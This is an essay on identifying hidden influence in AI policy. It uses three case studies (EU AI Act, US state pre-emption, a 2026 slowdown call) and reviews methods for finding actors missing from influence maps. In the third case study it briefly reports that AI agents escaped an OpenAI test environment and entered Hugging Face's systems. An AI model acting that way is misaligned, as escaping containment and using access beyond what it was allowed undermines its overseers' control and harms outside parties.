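A simpler explanation is that the three governments had votes and, according to TIME, were eager to promote AI innovation. France could have opposed strict rules because it wanted a domestic AI industry, regardless of who spoke for Mistral. Italy gives us a good reason to take this explanation seriously, because it signed the same paper despite having no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. American companies, which had lobbied to weaken the Act throughout its development, also stood to gain. Under the three governments' plan, the law would have covered an application such as ChatGPT in high-risk uses, but not GPT-4, the model underneath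 it.

There is moderate evidence that the map ranked Mistral and Aleph Alpha too low, but only weak evidence that O personally changed the French government's position.

#### The code of practice

Pliauskaite's map missed the experts who chaired the drafting of the code, as any map from 2023 would have, because the AI Office appointed them only in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the drafting. The chairs, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published three drafts, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025.

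The case for adding the chairs is stronger than the case for adding O, because the chairs wrote the drafts, and the drafts are public, so anyone can compare versions and see what changed. But the drafts don't show whose idea each change was, and developers, campaigners and the AI Office all sent the chairs comments. The chairs' role was also publicly announced, so the map was out of date, and checking the AI Office's announcements would have fixed it.

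Mistral's part in the later stage also suggests some caution about its power. A week before the code came out in 2025, its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone the Act's main duties by two years. The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, and Mistral then signed the code. Mistral supposedly changed three governments' positions in 2023, but perhaps that influence depended on those governments being in the middle of a negotiation, with votes they could still withhold.

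### The attempt to stop US states from regulating AI

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Lawyers call it pre-emption when federal law overrides state law. The decision to map is whether the Senate would keep the ban.

At the start of June, the map would have included President Trump, the Senate's 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee and championed the ban. It would also have included the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, and the governors and attorneys general whose powers were at stake. Among companies, Microsoft and Meta would have ranked high. The ban was their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and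 two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported them.

Sorting by policy field would also have helped. The Senate's version of the ban used broadband money to pressure the states. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the sum was supposed to be $500 million, but that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, feared a loophole put all $42 billion of a federal programme at risk. Child safety and copyright belonged on the map because state laws already covered parts of both.

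The map would probably have missed Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs the Article III Project, a conservative campaign group. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast, *War Room*, might have appeared under public attention, though not near the top.

#### From compromise to 99–1

The ban passed the House so quietly that opposition grew mainly afterwards, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, admitted she hadn't known the ban was in it and threatened to oppose the bill when it came back.

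State officials then organised against it. According to Inside Privacy, the opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. PBS reported that Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the governors' letter.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the ban's main Republican critics in the Senate, reached a compromise with Cruz over the last weekend of June. It cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including certain child safety laws. The most detailed account of what came next is by Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*:

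- At 8 a.m. on Monday 30 June, Davis telephoned Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of *War Room*. He thought the compromise was worse than the original.
- During the day they urged listeners to contact their senators. Davis later claimed that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn and told her that his audience would support her.
- At 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that she no longer accepted the compromise. An hour later she filed an amendment to remove the ban, with Cantwell as a co-sponsor.
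- Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, then signed on to it too.

The Senate approved the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

Davis told AP that he had meanwhile texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Trump made no statement that night.

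#### How much Davis and Bannon mattered

The main sources for Bannon and Davis's success are the two men themselves, and both had good reason to exaggerate it. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists also told Nguyen that the two deserved credit. This is better evidence because the lobbyists had opposed them, though a defeated lobbyist may prefer to blame a podcast than admit that the policy was unpopular. Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon persuaded her to drop the deal.

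Trump's silence is hard to interpret. According to the IAPP, Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", so Davis may have helped prevent a public endorsement. But Trump also wanted the whole bill to pass by 4 July, and defending an unpopular clause could have delayed it.

The huge margin doesn't measure anyone's influence, because once the ban was clearly going to lose, Republicans had little reason to vote for it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Influence is better judged by who got the opponents to 51 votes. On 27 June the Texas Tribune named four Republicans as ardent opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Together with 47 Democrats they made 51, so an analyst who counted public positions that day would have predicted a narrow defeat for the ban.

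Blackburn's compromise took that majority away, because without her the count was 50 to 50 and the Senate rejects an amendment on a tied vote. Davis and Bannon mattered if they changed her mind, or if they frightened other Republicans enough that the ban would have failed even without her vote. The governors, the attorneys general or the child safety groups could also have changed her mind. Her stated reason was that the compromise could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

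The formal map would have predicted the result quite well but the events of the last 24 hours badly. It would have ranked Microsoft, Meta and Sacks too high and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, too low. Adam Thierer, one of the institute's fellows, first proposed the ban in 2024, and about a year later it was in a bill that had passed the House. That is at least as impressive as what Davis and Bannon did, though a friendly committee chairman and several large companies had their own reasons to take up the idea.

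#### The move to executive action

Supporters of pre-emption tried again in late 2025 through the annual defence bill. According to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*, Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen spoke in favour of pre-emption, while Bannon and Florida governor Ron DeSantis attacked it. Congress again declined to pass it.

Trump then turned to his own powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps, none of which was a statute. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission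 asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could override some state AI laws.

The White House also influenced states without using any legal power over them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in that chamber. A map of who makes law in Utah would probably not have included the office that sent the letter.

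This is fairly good evidence of informal power because the letter is public and came before the bill failed. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, adds that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to reintroduce it. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary, 69.5% to 30.5%, so defying the White House doesn't seem to have hurt him with Republican voters.

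Colorado is a less clear case. In May its governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have helped bring about the change, but Polis had already expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

#### The position at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the states' AI laws. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed pre-empting them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a freeze of that length. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits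 and incident reporting.

In the November midterm elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association asked Congress on 22 November to leave states in charge of how people use AI in areas that states already oversee.

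The law firm WilmerHale considers broad pre-emption unlikely and notes in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that Cantwell, who has opposed overriding state laws, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. The industry also had a setback in Connecticut, where a trade association asked the governor in May to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

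Over the whole period from June 2025, formal powers explain most of the outcome. Supporters of a federal ban had money, the president's sympathy and powerful allies, but they never had a dependable majority in the Senate. Informal influence seems to have affected timing and individual bills more than the overall result.

### The call to slow frontier development

The third episode is harder to test because nobody put a proposal to a vote. The closest equivalent is the question of whether the US government or the developers would commit to a slower pace before the end of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised that question most directly.

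A map drawn on 1 July 2026 would have included Trump, the leaders of Congress, the heads of the large developers, and the suppliers of chips and capital. It would have put the Commerce Department near the top because of the June order against Anthropic, and listed the developers' staff under talent. It would also have shown that a company acting alone can slow its own work but not that of the others, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out.

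A single entry for the White House would have made the map too crude. A reporter for a conservative news site described four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI in January (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). One, led by Andreessen, wanted faster development, and the other three opposed it. In May, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, urged him to have AI models vetted before release. But the prevailing view inside the White House was still that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

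#### July to September 2026

An accident and pressure from employees led up to Amodei's essay. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,100 employees of various AI companies signed a letter as part of the call for a slowdown. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's alignment research, stayed at the company but put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

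Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wrote that the industry had to improve frontier models more slowly, and he promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the same step. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Amodei doubted much would follow internationally. He thought democracies felt they had to stay ahead of China, which limited how far they could slow down.

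By 14 September, Trump had rejected the idea of guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Greg Brockman, a donor to Leading the Future, signed for OpenAI.

The accord fits on one page, has no legal force and doesn't slow anything down. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out its four layers: controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees it all. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe one way of testing.

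#### Who shaped the accord

Amodei's essay may explain only part of the accord, which came 17 days later. The accord asks companies to make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That sounds like a response to the accident in July, which worried people who had no interest in a slowdown. The accord's outside auditor is closer to the outside evaluators in Amodei's essay, but weaker, because he had promised evaluators permanent access. The accord leaves out the essay's main point, the pace of development.

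The employees' influence is even harder to judge. The letter and Coxon's resignation came before the accord, and developers badly need skilled staff, but there is no good public evidence that either event changed Amodei's mind, let alone Trump's. Amodei could have written the same essay because of what he saw inside his own company. The letter does show that many employees were willing to take a public position. The map should include them as a group that could threaten to leave, with their influence on the accord marked as unknown.

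Formal power explains more here than in either of the other episodes. The president publicly opposed binding rules. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies controlled their own models and could make whatever commitments they chose. Given these positions, an analyst would expect roughly this outcome, a voluntary accord, even without the influence of a hidden adviser.

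The map would still have been a poor guide to who signed. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon have enormous resources, so a resource map would have placed them alongside several of the companies that did sign. Microsoft may have seen no need to sign because it had published its own draft code of conduct for its models two weeks earlier, but that is a guess.

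#### What happened by December

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined it, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. An analyst who had watched the Commerce Department in June would probably have expected it to take the lead. Clayton would have been very hard to identify as a key figure on 1 July, because his confirmation hearing for the intelligence post was not until 15 July.

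The Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Some of these groups would rank very low on a resource map. They may now get access, though not necessarily influence.

In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the new task force will absorb the work of the AI Task Force announced in January and advise on legislation. The fight over state laws and the oversight of frontier companies therefore now overlap inside one department, which an analyst who mapped them separately could miss.

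The accord's signatories met administration officials on 3 December. They agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the promises easier to check. As of that meeting, the companies had not agreed on a slower pace.

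Jensen Huang, one of the six signatories, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues recount that Trump and Vance then pressed the directors, and that Huang was chief executive again by 23 November. No law gives a president a say in who runs Nvidia. The reversal is much stronger evidence of informal power than anything known about the accord, because the board had stated its position before the pressure and changed it within days. But the episode concerns a company's leadership, and nobody has shown that it changed an AI rule.

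The new Congress could reopen the question of binding rules. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. A map of the next dispute would need to include these members, and the White House could probably rank a little lower on it than in September.

### Hits, misses and wrong rankings

| Episode | Hits | Misses | Wrong rankings | Evidence for the errors |
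|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU foundation models | The Parliament, the Commission, Spain, France, Germany, Italy | Cédric O; later, the chairs who drafted the code | Mistral and Aleph Alpha too low | Moderate for the companies, weak for O's personal effect, strong for the chairs |
| US state laws | Cruz, Blackburn, governors, attorneys general | Davis; the White House office that wrote to Utah | Microsoft, Meta and Sacks too high; Bannon and R Street too low | Moderate for Davis and Bannon, who are also the main witnesses; fairly good for Utah |
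| Slowing frontier development | Trump, Vance, the heads of the developers | Clayton | Commerce Department probably too high; employees unclear | Strong that Clayton got the post; too early to judge his effect |

The misses have different causes. O and Davis had personal access that an organisation's resources would not reveal. The code's chairs and Clayton took up formal posts after the map's date, so their absence is no evidence that the map underrates informal power.

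Three episodes are too few to show how often the map misses an important name. Even if an analyst had picked them at random and found an important name missing every time, the true share of disputes with such a gap could still be as low as about 37%, because that rate would produce three misses in a row about one time in 20. These episodes are also not a random sample. All three are prominent disputes, two are American, and reporters wrote about the first two partly because outsiders seemed to have beaten the obvious favourites, whereas votes that go as expected rarely get long articles.

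The scores also depend on how the analyst draws the map. Newspapers had already named O, so a more thorough analyst might have listed him, while a less thorough one might have forgotten the governors.

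## Methods for finding the actors a map has missed

Researchers have three standard ways of finding powerful people: looking up who holds important posts (the positional method), asking informed people who matters (the reputational method), and studying who took part in decisions (the decisional method). Each tends to miss different people, so an analyst who has relied on one can often find missing actors by trying another.

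### Posts, reputations and decisions

The positional method takes the least work. For the release rule, an analyst could list the ministers, committee chairs, agency heads and chief executives from public websites in a day or two. The sociologist C. Wright Mills applied the method to the whole United States in *The Power Elite* (1956), which studied the people who ran the largest companies, the federal government and the armed forces. The method misses anyone whose influence doesn't come from a post, such as the adviser in the worked example of Coleman's model, and it includes people with impressive titles but very little influence.

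Floyd Hunter developed the reputational method in *Community Power Structure* (1953), a study of Atlanta. He first used people's positions to list more than 175 who were prominent in business, government, civic groups and high society. Fourteen judges who knew the city then cut the list to 40 top leaders. Hunter interviewed 27 of them and asked which ten they would choose to lead a project that needed leaders nearly everyone would accept. Most of the leading names were businessmen. According to the encyclopedia article *Community Power Studies*, he concluded that business could determine the city's policy agenda.

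The great advantage of asking respondents is that they can name someone who holds no office. But they can only name people whose influence they can see, and they may all miss a person who works through a single trusted official. The question also assumes that there are leaders to find, and people asked for ten names will usually give ten even if nobody runs the city.

Dahl complained in 1958 that Hunter had not examined specific decisions. In his own study of New Haven, he counted how often each person started a proposal that the city adopted, or blocked someone else's. This method ties each name to something the person did, so it gives the best evidence of the three. As Bachrach and Baratz pointed out, it misses people who kept a proposal from coming up at all. It also misses people who acted before the analyst's account begins. The sociologist G. William Domhoff challenged Dahl's findings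 on the city's redevelopment in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, arguing that business leaders and Yale University had worked on the plans before the mayor took them up.

Perhaps the two cities really were different. *Power structure research*, on Domhoff's website Who Rules America?, reports that later studies of Atlanta using both the reputational and decisional methods showed Hunter was right about that city. Domhoff sides with Hunter, so he is not neutral. But if both methods give the same result for Atlanta, the choice of method can't be the whole reason Hunter and Dahl disagreed.

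The fight over state AI laws in 2025 shows how the methods complement each other. A list of official posts would have included Ted Cruz and David Sacks. A study of amendments and votes would have added Marsha Blackburn. Finding Mike Davis, who called Steve Bannon on the last morning, required asking people who were involved.

### Whether people know who is powerful

Fischer and Sciarini (2015), in *Unpacking reputational power*, tested the reputational method on 10 political decisions in Switzerland. They examined why one actor calls another powerful, and divided the causes into intended ones, which a measure of power should pick up, and unintended ones. Formal authority is an example of the first kind, and working with the respondent is an example of the second. They separated these causes with exponential random graph models, which estimate how much more likely one actor is to name another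 when, for instance, the two work together. The models account for the fact that answers within a network are not independent.

Fischer and Sciarini called the results "overall reassuring". Respondents tended to name actors with formal authority or a central place in the network, according to the summary in *Network ties, institutional roles and advocacy tactics* (Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, 2021). But respondents also systematically attributed more power to actors they collaborated with. Fischer and Sciarini suspect self-promotion, since powerful partners make the respondent look important too, or misperception, perhaps because people see more of what their partners do. Some of the pattern could also be accurate, because people have good reason to seek out powerful partners.

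Wagner and colleagues surveyed organisations involved in climate policy in Czechia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Portugal and Sweden. Network ties and institutional roles predicted a reputation for influence better than tactics such as lobbying or media campaigns did. A survey of this kind probably favours established organisations, so it might have ranked a newcomer such as Mistral too low in 2023.

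One precaution is to count nominations from collaborators separately. Suppose 12 people answer a survey about the release rule. Six name a think tank and five name an official, so the think tank seems to come first. But five of the think tank's nominations come from the six people who work with it, while only one of the official's comes from the two who work with her. Among the people who don't work with each actor, one of six named the think tank and four of ten named the official.

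Opponents are useful respondents for the same reason, though political scientists have suggested that people exaggerate their opponents' influence. According to the research institute Eawag, the Swiss evidence for this is inconclusive, and in some cases actors underestimated their opponents' influence.

Even an accurate reputation for influence does not prove that an actor affected a particular rule. Lobbyists' own estimates of their influence agree to some extent with their reputation among others, but both seem to be rather different from how often they get the policy they asked for.

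### Snowball sampling from several starting points

Snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others, can miss actors because people mostly suggest people they know. A sample that starts with one think tank's contacts could run to 20 interviews without leaving their circle, and the repeated names would make the list look complete.

It works better to start several chains in places that have little contact with one another:

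1. Choose four or five people from different policy fields and from both sides of the dispute. For the release rule they might be an engineer at a testing laboratory, a lobbyist for a small developer, an aide to an opposition legislator, a trade reporter and a retired licensing official.
2. Check that they don't work together or depend on the same funder.
3. Ask about events before asking about importance in general. "Who changed the testing clause?" and "Whose objection would have stopped it?" are better questions than "Who is powerful?" It also helps to ask who mattered without having any official part.
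4. Write down who named whom, and whether they work together.
5. Interview the new people, starting with anyone whom two separate chains have reached, and repeat.

The overlap between chains gives a rough estimate of how many people are still missing. Suppose one chain yields 12 influential people, another yields 10, and six people appear in both. The second chain includes half of the people in the first. If its 10 people are also half of all the influential people, the total is 20. The two chains together include 16 different people, so about four are missing.

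Ecologists use this calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake, assuming that the two samples are independent and that every fish is equally easy to catch. Ministers are much easier to find than private advisers, and every chain will probably reach the minister. Both problems increase the overlap between the samples and make the estimate too low, so the analyst should treat four as a rough minimum.

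### Net-Map

Interviewees often know about relationships they wouldn't think to mention. Eva Schiffer developed Net-Map, a method that gets them to draw those relationships on paper. In *Tracing Power and Influence in Networks* (2008), Schiffer and Waale describe using it with the White Volta Basin Board, a 17-member body that coordinates water management in northern Ghana. The equipment is a large sheet of paper, sticky notes, pens in several colours, board game figures and about 80 draughts pieces.

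An interview about the release rule would go roughly like this:

1. The interviewer asks a precise question, such as "Who could influence the testing clause before the vote?"
2. The interviewee writes the name of each actor on a note and places the notes on the sheet.
3. The interviewee draws arrows between them, using a different colour for each kind of link. In Ghana these included formal command, money and advice.
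4. The interviewee stacks draughts pieces beside each actor to make an "influence tower", and explains why some towers are higher than others.
5. The interviewee marks each actor's goal, for example whether it supports the testing clause.

The finished sheet can help the interviewer ask questions that would be awkward without it. If an actor has a high influence tower but no arrows for command or money, the interviewer can ask where the influence comes from while the interviewee is still looking at the sheet. The *Net Map Manual* (2018) also suggests looking for influential actors whose goals differ from the user's own.

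The most complicated sheet in the Ghanaian study had 47 actors, all drawn from an interview without a computer, but it shows only what the interviewee believes. A later guide, *Net-Map* (2024), recommends the method when observational data are scarce or researchers can't reach the entire network. One person's tower of five pieces may mean the same as another's tower of ten, so the order of the towers is easier to compare than their height. It also seems wise to interview people separately before bringing them together, because a junior official may not want to build a high tower for the minister's friend in front of colleagues.

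### Finding brokers with betweenness

Links from interviews or records can also show who connects otherwise separate groups. The usual measure is betweenness, which counts how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. For a person v it is

b(v) = Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st

The sum covers every pair of other people, s and t. The number of shortest routes between them is σ_st, and σ_st(v) is the number of those routes that pass through v. If a pair has two shortest routes and v is on one of them, v gets half a point for that pair.

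In an invented network of five people, Ana and Ben work for a developer and know each other, and Dora and Emil work for a ministry and know each other. Clara, at a think tank, knows all four, and there are no other links. Any contact between the developer and the ministry has to go through Clara, so she gets a point for each of four pairs (Ana and Dora, Ana and Emil, Ben and Dora, and Ben and Emil), and everyone else gets zero.

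Now suppose Ben and Dora also text each other, which nobody had recorded. They no longer need Clara to reach each other. Ben can reach Emil through either Clara or Dora, and Ana can reach Dora through either Clara or Ben, so Clara gets half a point for each pair. Only Ana and Emil still depend on her entirely.

| Person | Betweenness without the private link | Betweenness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 |
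| Ben | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clara | 4 | 2 |
| Dora | 0 | 0.5 |
| Emil | 0 | 0 |

A single missing link doubled Clara's score. That is a serious problem for a study of informal power, because private contacts are most likely to be missing.

Betweenness can't identify a person who isn't in the data either. If the analyst had never heard of Clara, the network would be two pairs with no connection between them. But if the developer's staff seem to know what is in the ministry's drafts even though the data show no contact, somebody must be passing on the information.

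In *Structural and Institutional Determinants of Influence Reputation*, Ingold and Leifeld (2016) studied five national and local policy networks and found that actors with higher betweenness tended to have stronger reputations for influence. Betweenness is still a poor general measure of power. Schiffer and Waale give the example of a donor whose only link is the money it gives to one local department. The donor has very low betweenness but may have a lot of influence over policy. Emil could be in a similar position if he is the aide whose advice the minister always takes.

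### Tracing a clause back to its source

Process tracing reconstructs the steps that led to an outcome and tests rival explanations for them. To find missing actors, it makes sense to work backwards from the final text:

1. Choose a clause that matters and collect every available version in date order.
2. Find the first version that contains the new wording.
3. List the people who could edit that version and the documents they had received by then.
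4. Search earlier bills, reports and consultation responses for the same unusual wording.
5. Write down at least two explanations for the change and decide what evidence would distinguish them.
6. Look for that evidence, and interview the people who did the drafting.

Suppose the final release rule gives outside testers "thirty working days of continuous access". The second draft says nothing about access, the third contains the phrase, and a testing laboratory used the same words in a letter six weeks earlier. If the drafter could not have seen the letter or learned its contents until after finishing the third draft, the laboratory was not the source. Political scientists call this a hoop test, which can rule out an explanation but cannot confirm one. An email in which the drafter copied the phrase from the letter would be a "smoking gun", meaning strong evidence that the laboratory was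 the source. Not finding one would mean little, because the drafter might have copied the phrase without mentioning it to anyone.

A matching phrase is stronger evidence when the match would be unlikely under other explanations. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% chance that the laboratory was the source, or odds of 1 to 4. If the match is ten times as likely under this explanation as under the alternatives, the odds become 10 to 4, or about 71%. If the phrase is common in testing contracts, the match may be only 1.5 times as likely, and the probability rises to 27%. These multipliers are judgements, but readers can dispute them if the analyst writes them down.

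EU laws are fairly well suited to this method. Negotiators work from a table that sets out the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council beside the compromise text. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU's General Court ruled that the Parliament can't have a general policy of refusing access to such tables.

The analyst should trace deletions as carefully as additions, because an actor who got a testing requirement removed leaves no words in the final rule. If an idea never reached a first draft, there is no text to trace, so interviews are the only real option.

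### Public records and their gaps

The analyst can compare the names and dates in official records with the drafts. A meeting in the week before a clause changed is worth asking about, although many meetings have nothing to do with the clause. Each kind of record has gaps that the analyst can learn in advance.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US lobbying reports | Clients, spending, lobbyists' names, and the bills and agencies they lobbied on | The particular officials they contacted |
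| European Commission meeting lists | Dates, organisations and subjects of senior staff's meetings with lobbyists | Contact with junior staff, and chance conversations |
| British ministers' meetings | The organisation and a short statement of purpose | What anybody said, and most texts and calls |
| Germany's lobby register | Clients, spending, the bills concerned and, since 2024, important position papers | Whether an official acted on them |
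| Funders' databases and US tax filings | Grants, recipients and amounts | Recent grants, and often the donor behind an intermediary |

The legal definition of a lobbyist creates another gap. In the United States, a person who spends less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying doesn't have to be listed as a lobbyist for that client. Britain's statutory register covers consultants who lobby for others, but not a company's own staff. A chief executive who phones a minister twice a year might therefore be missing from both countries' registers.

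Diaries and registers can show that a person had the opportunity to influence a rule, and occasionally that the person had none, for instance because the meeting took place after the text was final. A week without entries in a minister's diary doesn't prove that nobody contacted the minister.

### What AI policy studies have learned from public texts

Speeches, consultation responses and newspaper articles are easier to collect than diaries, and are now a common source for studies of AI policy. *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) used discourse network analysis, which connects actors to the issues they raise, to study 6,421 statements about AI from German parliamentary debates, government consultations and newspapers. Most actors treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation. The governing parties stressed the issues in the national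 AI strategy, opposition parties raised very different ones, and ministries mostly kept to their own subjects.

Actors linked in such a network talked about the same issue but may never have met. The match between the governing parties and the strategy also doesn't show who influenced whom, since the parties could have shaped the strategy or defended it afterwards. Lemke and colleagues cite research showing that citizen groups tend to work through visible venues such as the media, while consultations and informal meetings with government favour business. Relying on newspapers could therefore make citizen groups look more important than they are.

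A related analysis, published by the German project reframe[tech], looked only at the government's 2018 consultation on the AI strategy. Of the 91 participating organisations, which made 818 comments, 45 were companies or business groups and only seven were public interest groups, including trade unions and a consumer federation. Companies, business groups and scientific organisations formed a cluster at the centre of the network, but they were central because of the topics they raised, not because anyone depended on them. The list of participants helps find organisations missing from a map, but it is weak evidence of their influence, since open consultations also attract some very unimportant actors.

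The European Commission held a larger consultation in 2020, before it proposed the AI Act, and received 1,216 contributions. More than a third (460) did not identify the contributor, a large gap for anyone looking for missing actors. The 505 contributions from identified organisations in the EU give a fair picture of what different groups wanted. On a scale from 1 to 5, businesses scored about 3.9 for concern about AI and NGOs about 4.6. For the importance of mandatory requirements, the scores were about 4.2 and 4.7. So businesses wanted somewhat looser rules but still supported regulation, at least in their answers to the Commission.

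These answers can fill in the position column of a map. They are evidence of influence only if the analyst compares them with the law that followed. A match is still weak evidence, because when nearly everybody asks for mandatory requirements and gets them, the match doesn't show which group influenced the law.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence in 13,698 comments sent to US federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI. Removing very short comments, mass campaigns and some other material left 2,664 comments, from which language models extracted the citations. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often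 as businesses did.

The most useful result for a map is that 38 commenters, 5% of the total, produced 55% of all citations by commenters to their own organisation's work. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An analyst could check whether a map includes these 38, because they have made an unusual effort to put their own evidence in front of regulators.

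Tran and colleagues say they don't know what effect the citations had, because many of the proceedings had not led to a regulation and so had no outcome to compare. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment only to show a court that they considered it. Businesses may have more influence than their low number of citations suggests, because a company with good access may not need to put its best arguments in a public comment.

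### An order of work, and when to stop

The cheap methods should come first, because they make the expensive ones more productive. An interviewer who already knows when a clause changed can ask much better questions. A workable order is:

1. Fix the decision and the date, and list everyone with a formal role.
2. Trace two or three important clauses, including at least one that somebody removed.
3. Search the public records for contacts around the dates when those clauses changed.
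4. Start four or five snowball chains, and use Net-Map with interviewees who know the process well.
5. Combine the links, and look for brokers and for groups that seem to share information without any recorded contact.
6. Add the new actors, revise the entries for resources and fields, and see whether the ranking changes.

A reasonable stopping rule is to end the search when ten interviews in a row, spread over at least three chains, have produced no new person who could plausibly change the decision. Every policy field on the map should also have had at least one starting point. This rule can end the search too early. If each interview still had a one in four chance of turning up somebody new, ten in a row would produce nobody about 6% of the time.

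Analysts often run out of money or time before they meet the stopping rule. In that case, the map should give the number of interviews, the date of the last one, and the fields in which nobody agreed to talk. It should also have an expiry date, perhaps the next election or the next published draft.

### Recording confidence and naming people

A single confidence score for each actor would mix up access with effect on the rule. These invented entries for the release rule keep the two apart:

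| Actor | Evidence | Confidence in access | Confidence in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | The drafter's email shows text copied from its letter | High | High |
| Minister's adviser | Two officials from different departments describe a call before the minister signed | Medium | Low |
| Investor | One meeting in the minister's diary | High | Unknown |
| Campaign group | Frequent press coverage, no known contact with officials | Low | Unknown |

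Analysts should also record in each entry what evidence would change their mind. For the adviser, that could be a draft from before the call, which would show whether the minister had already settled the text. Two witnesses count as separate sources only if they didn't get the story from each other or from the same article, as often happens.

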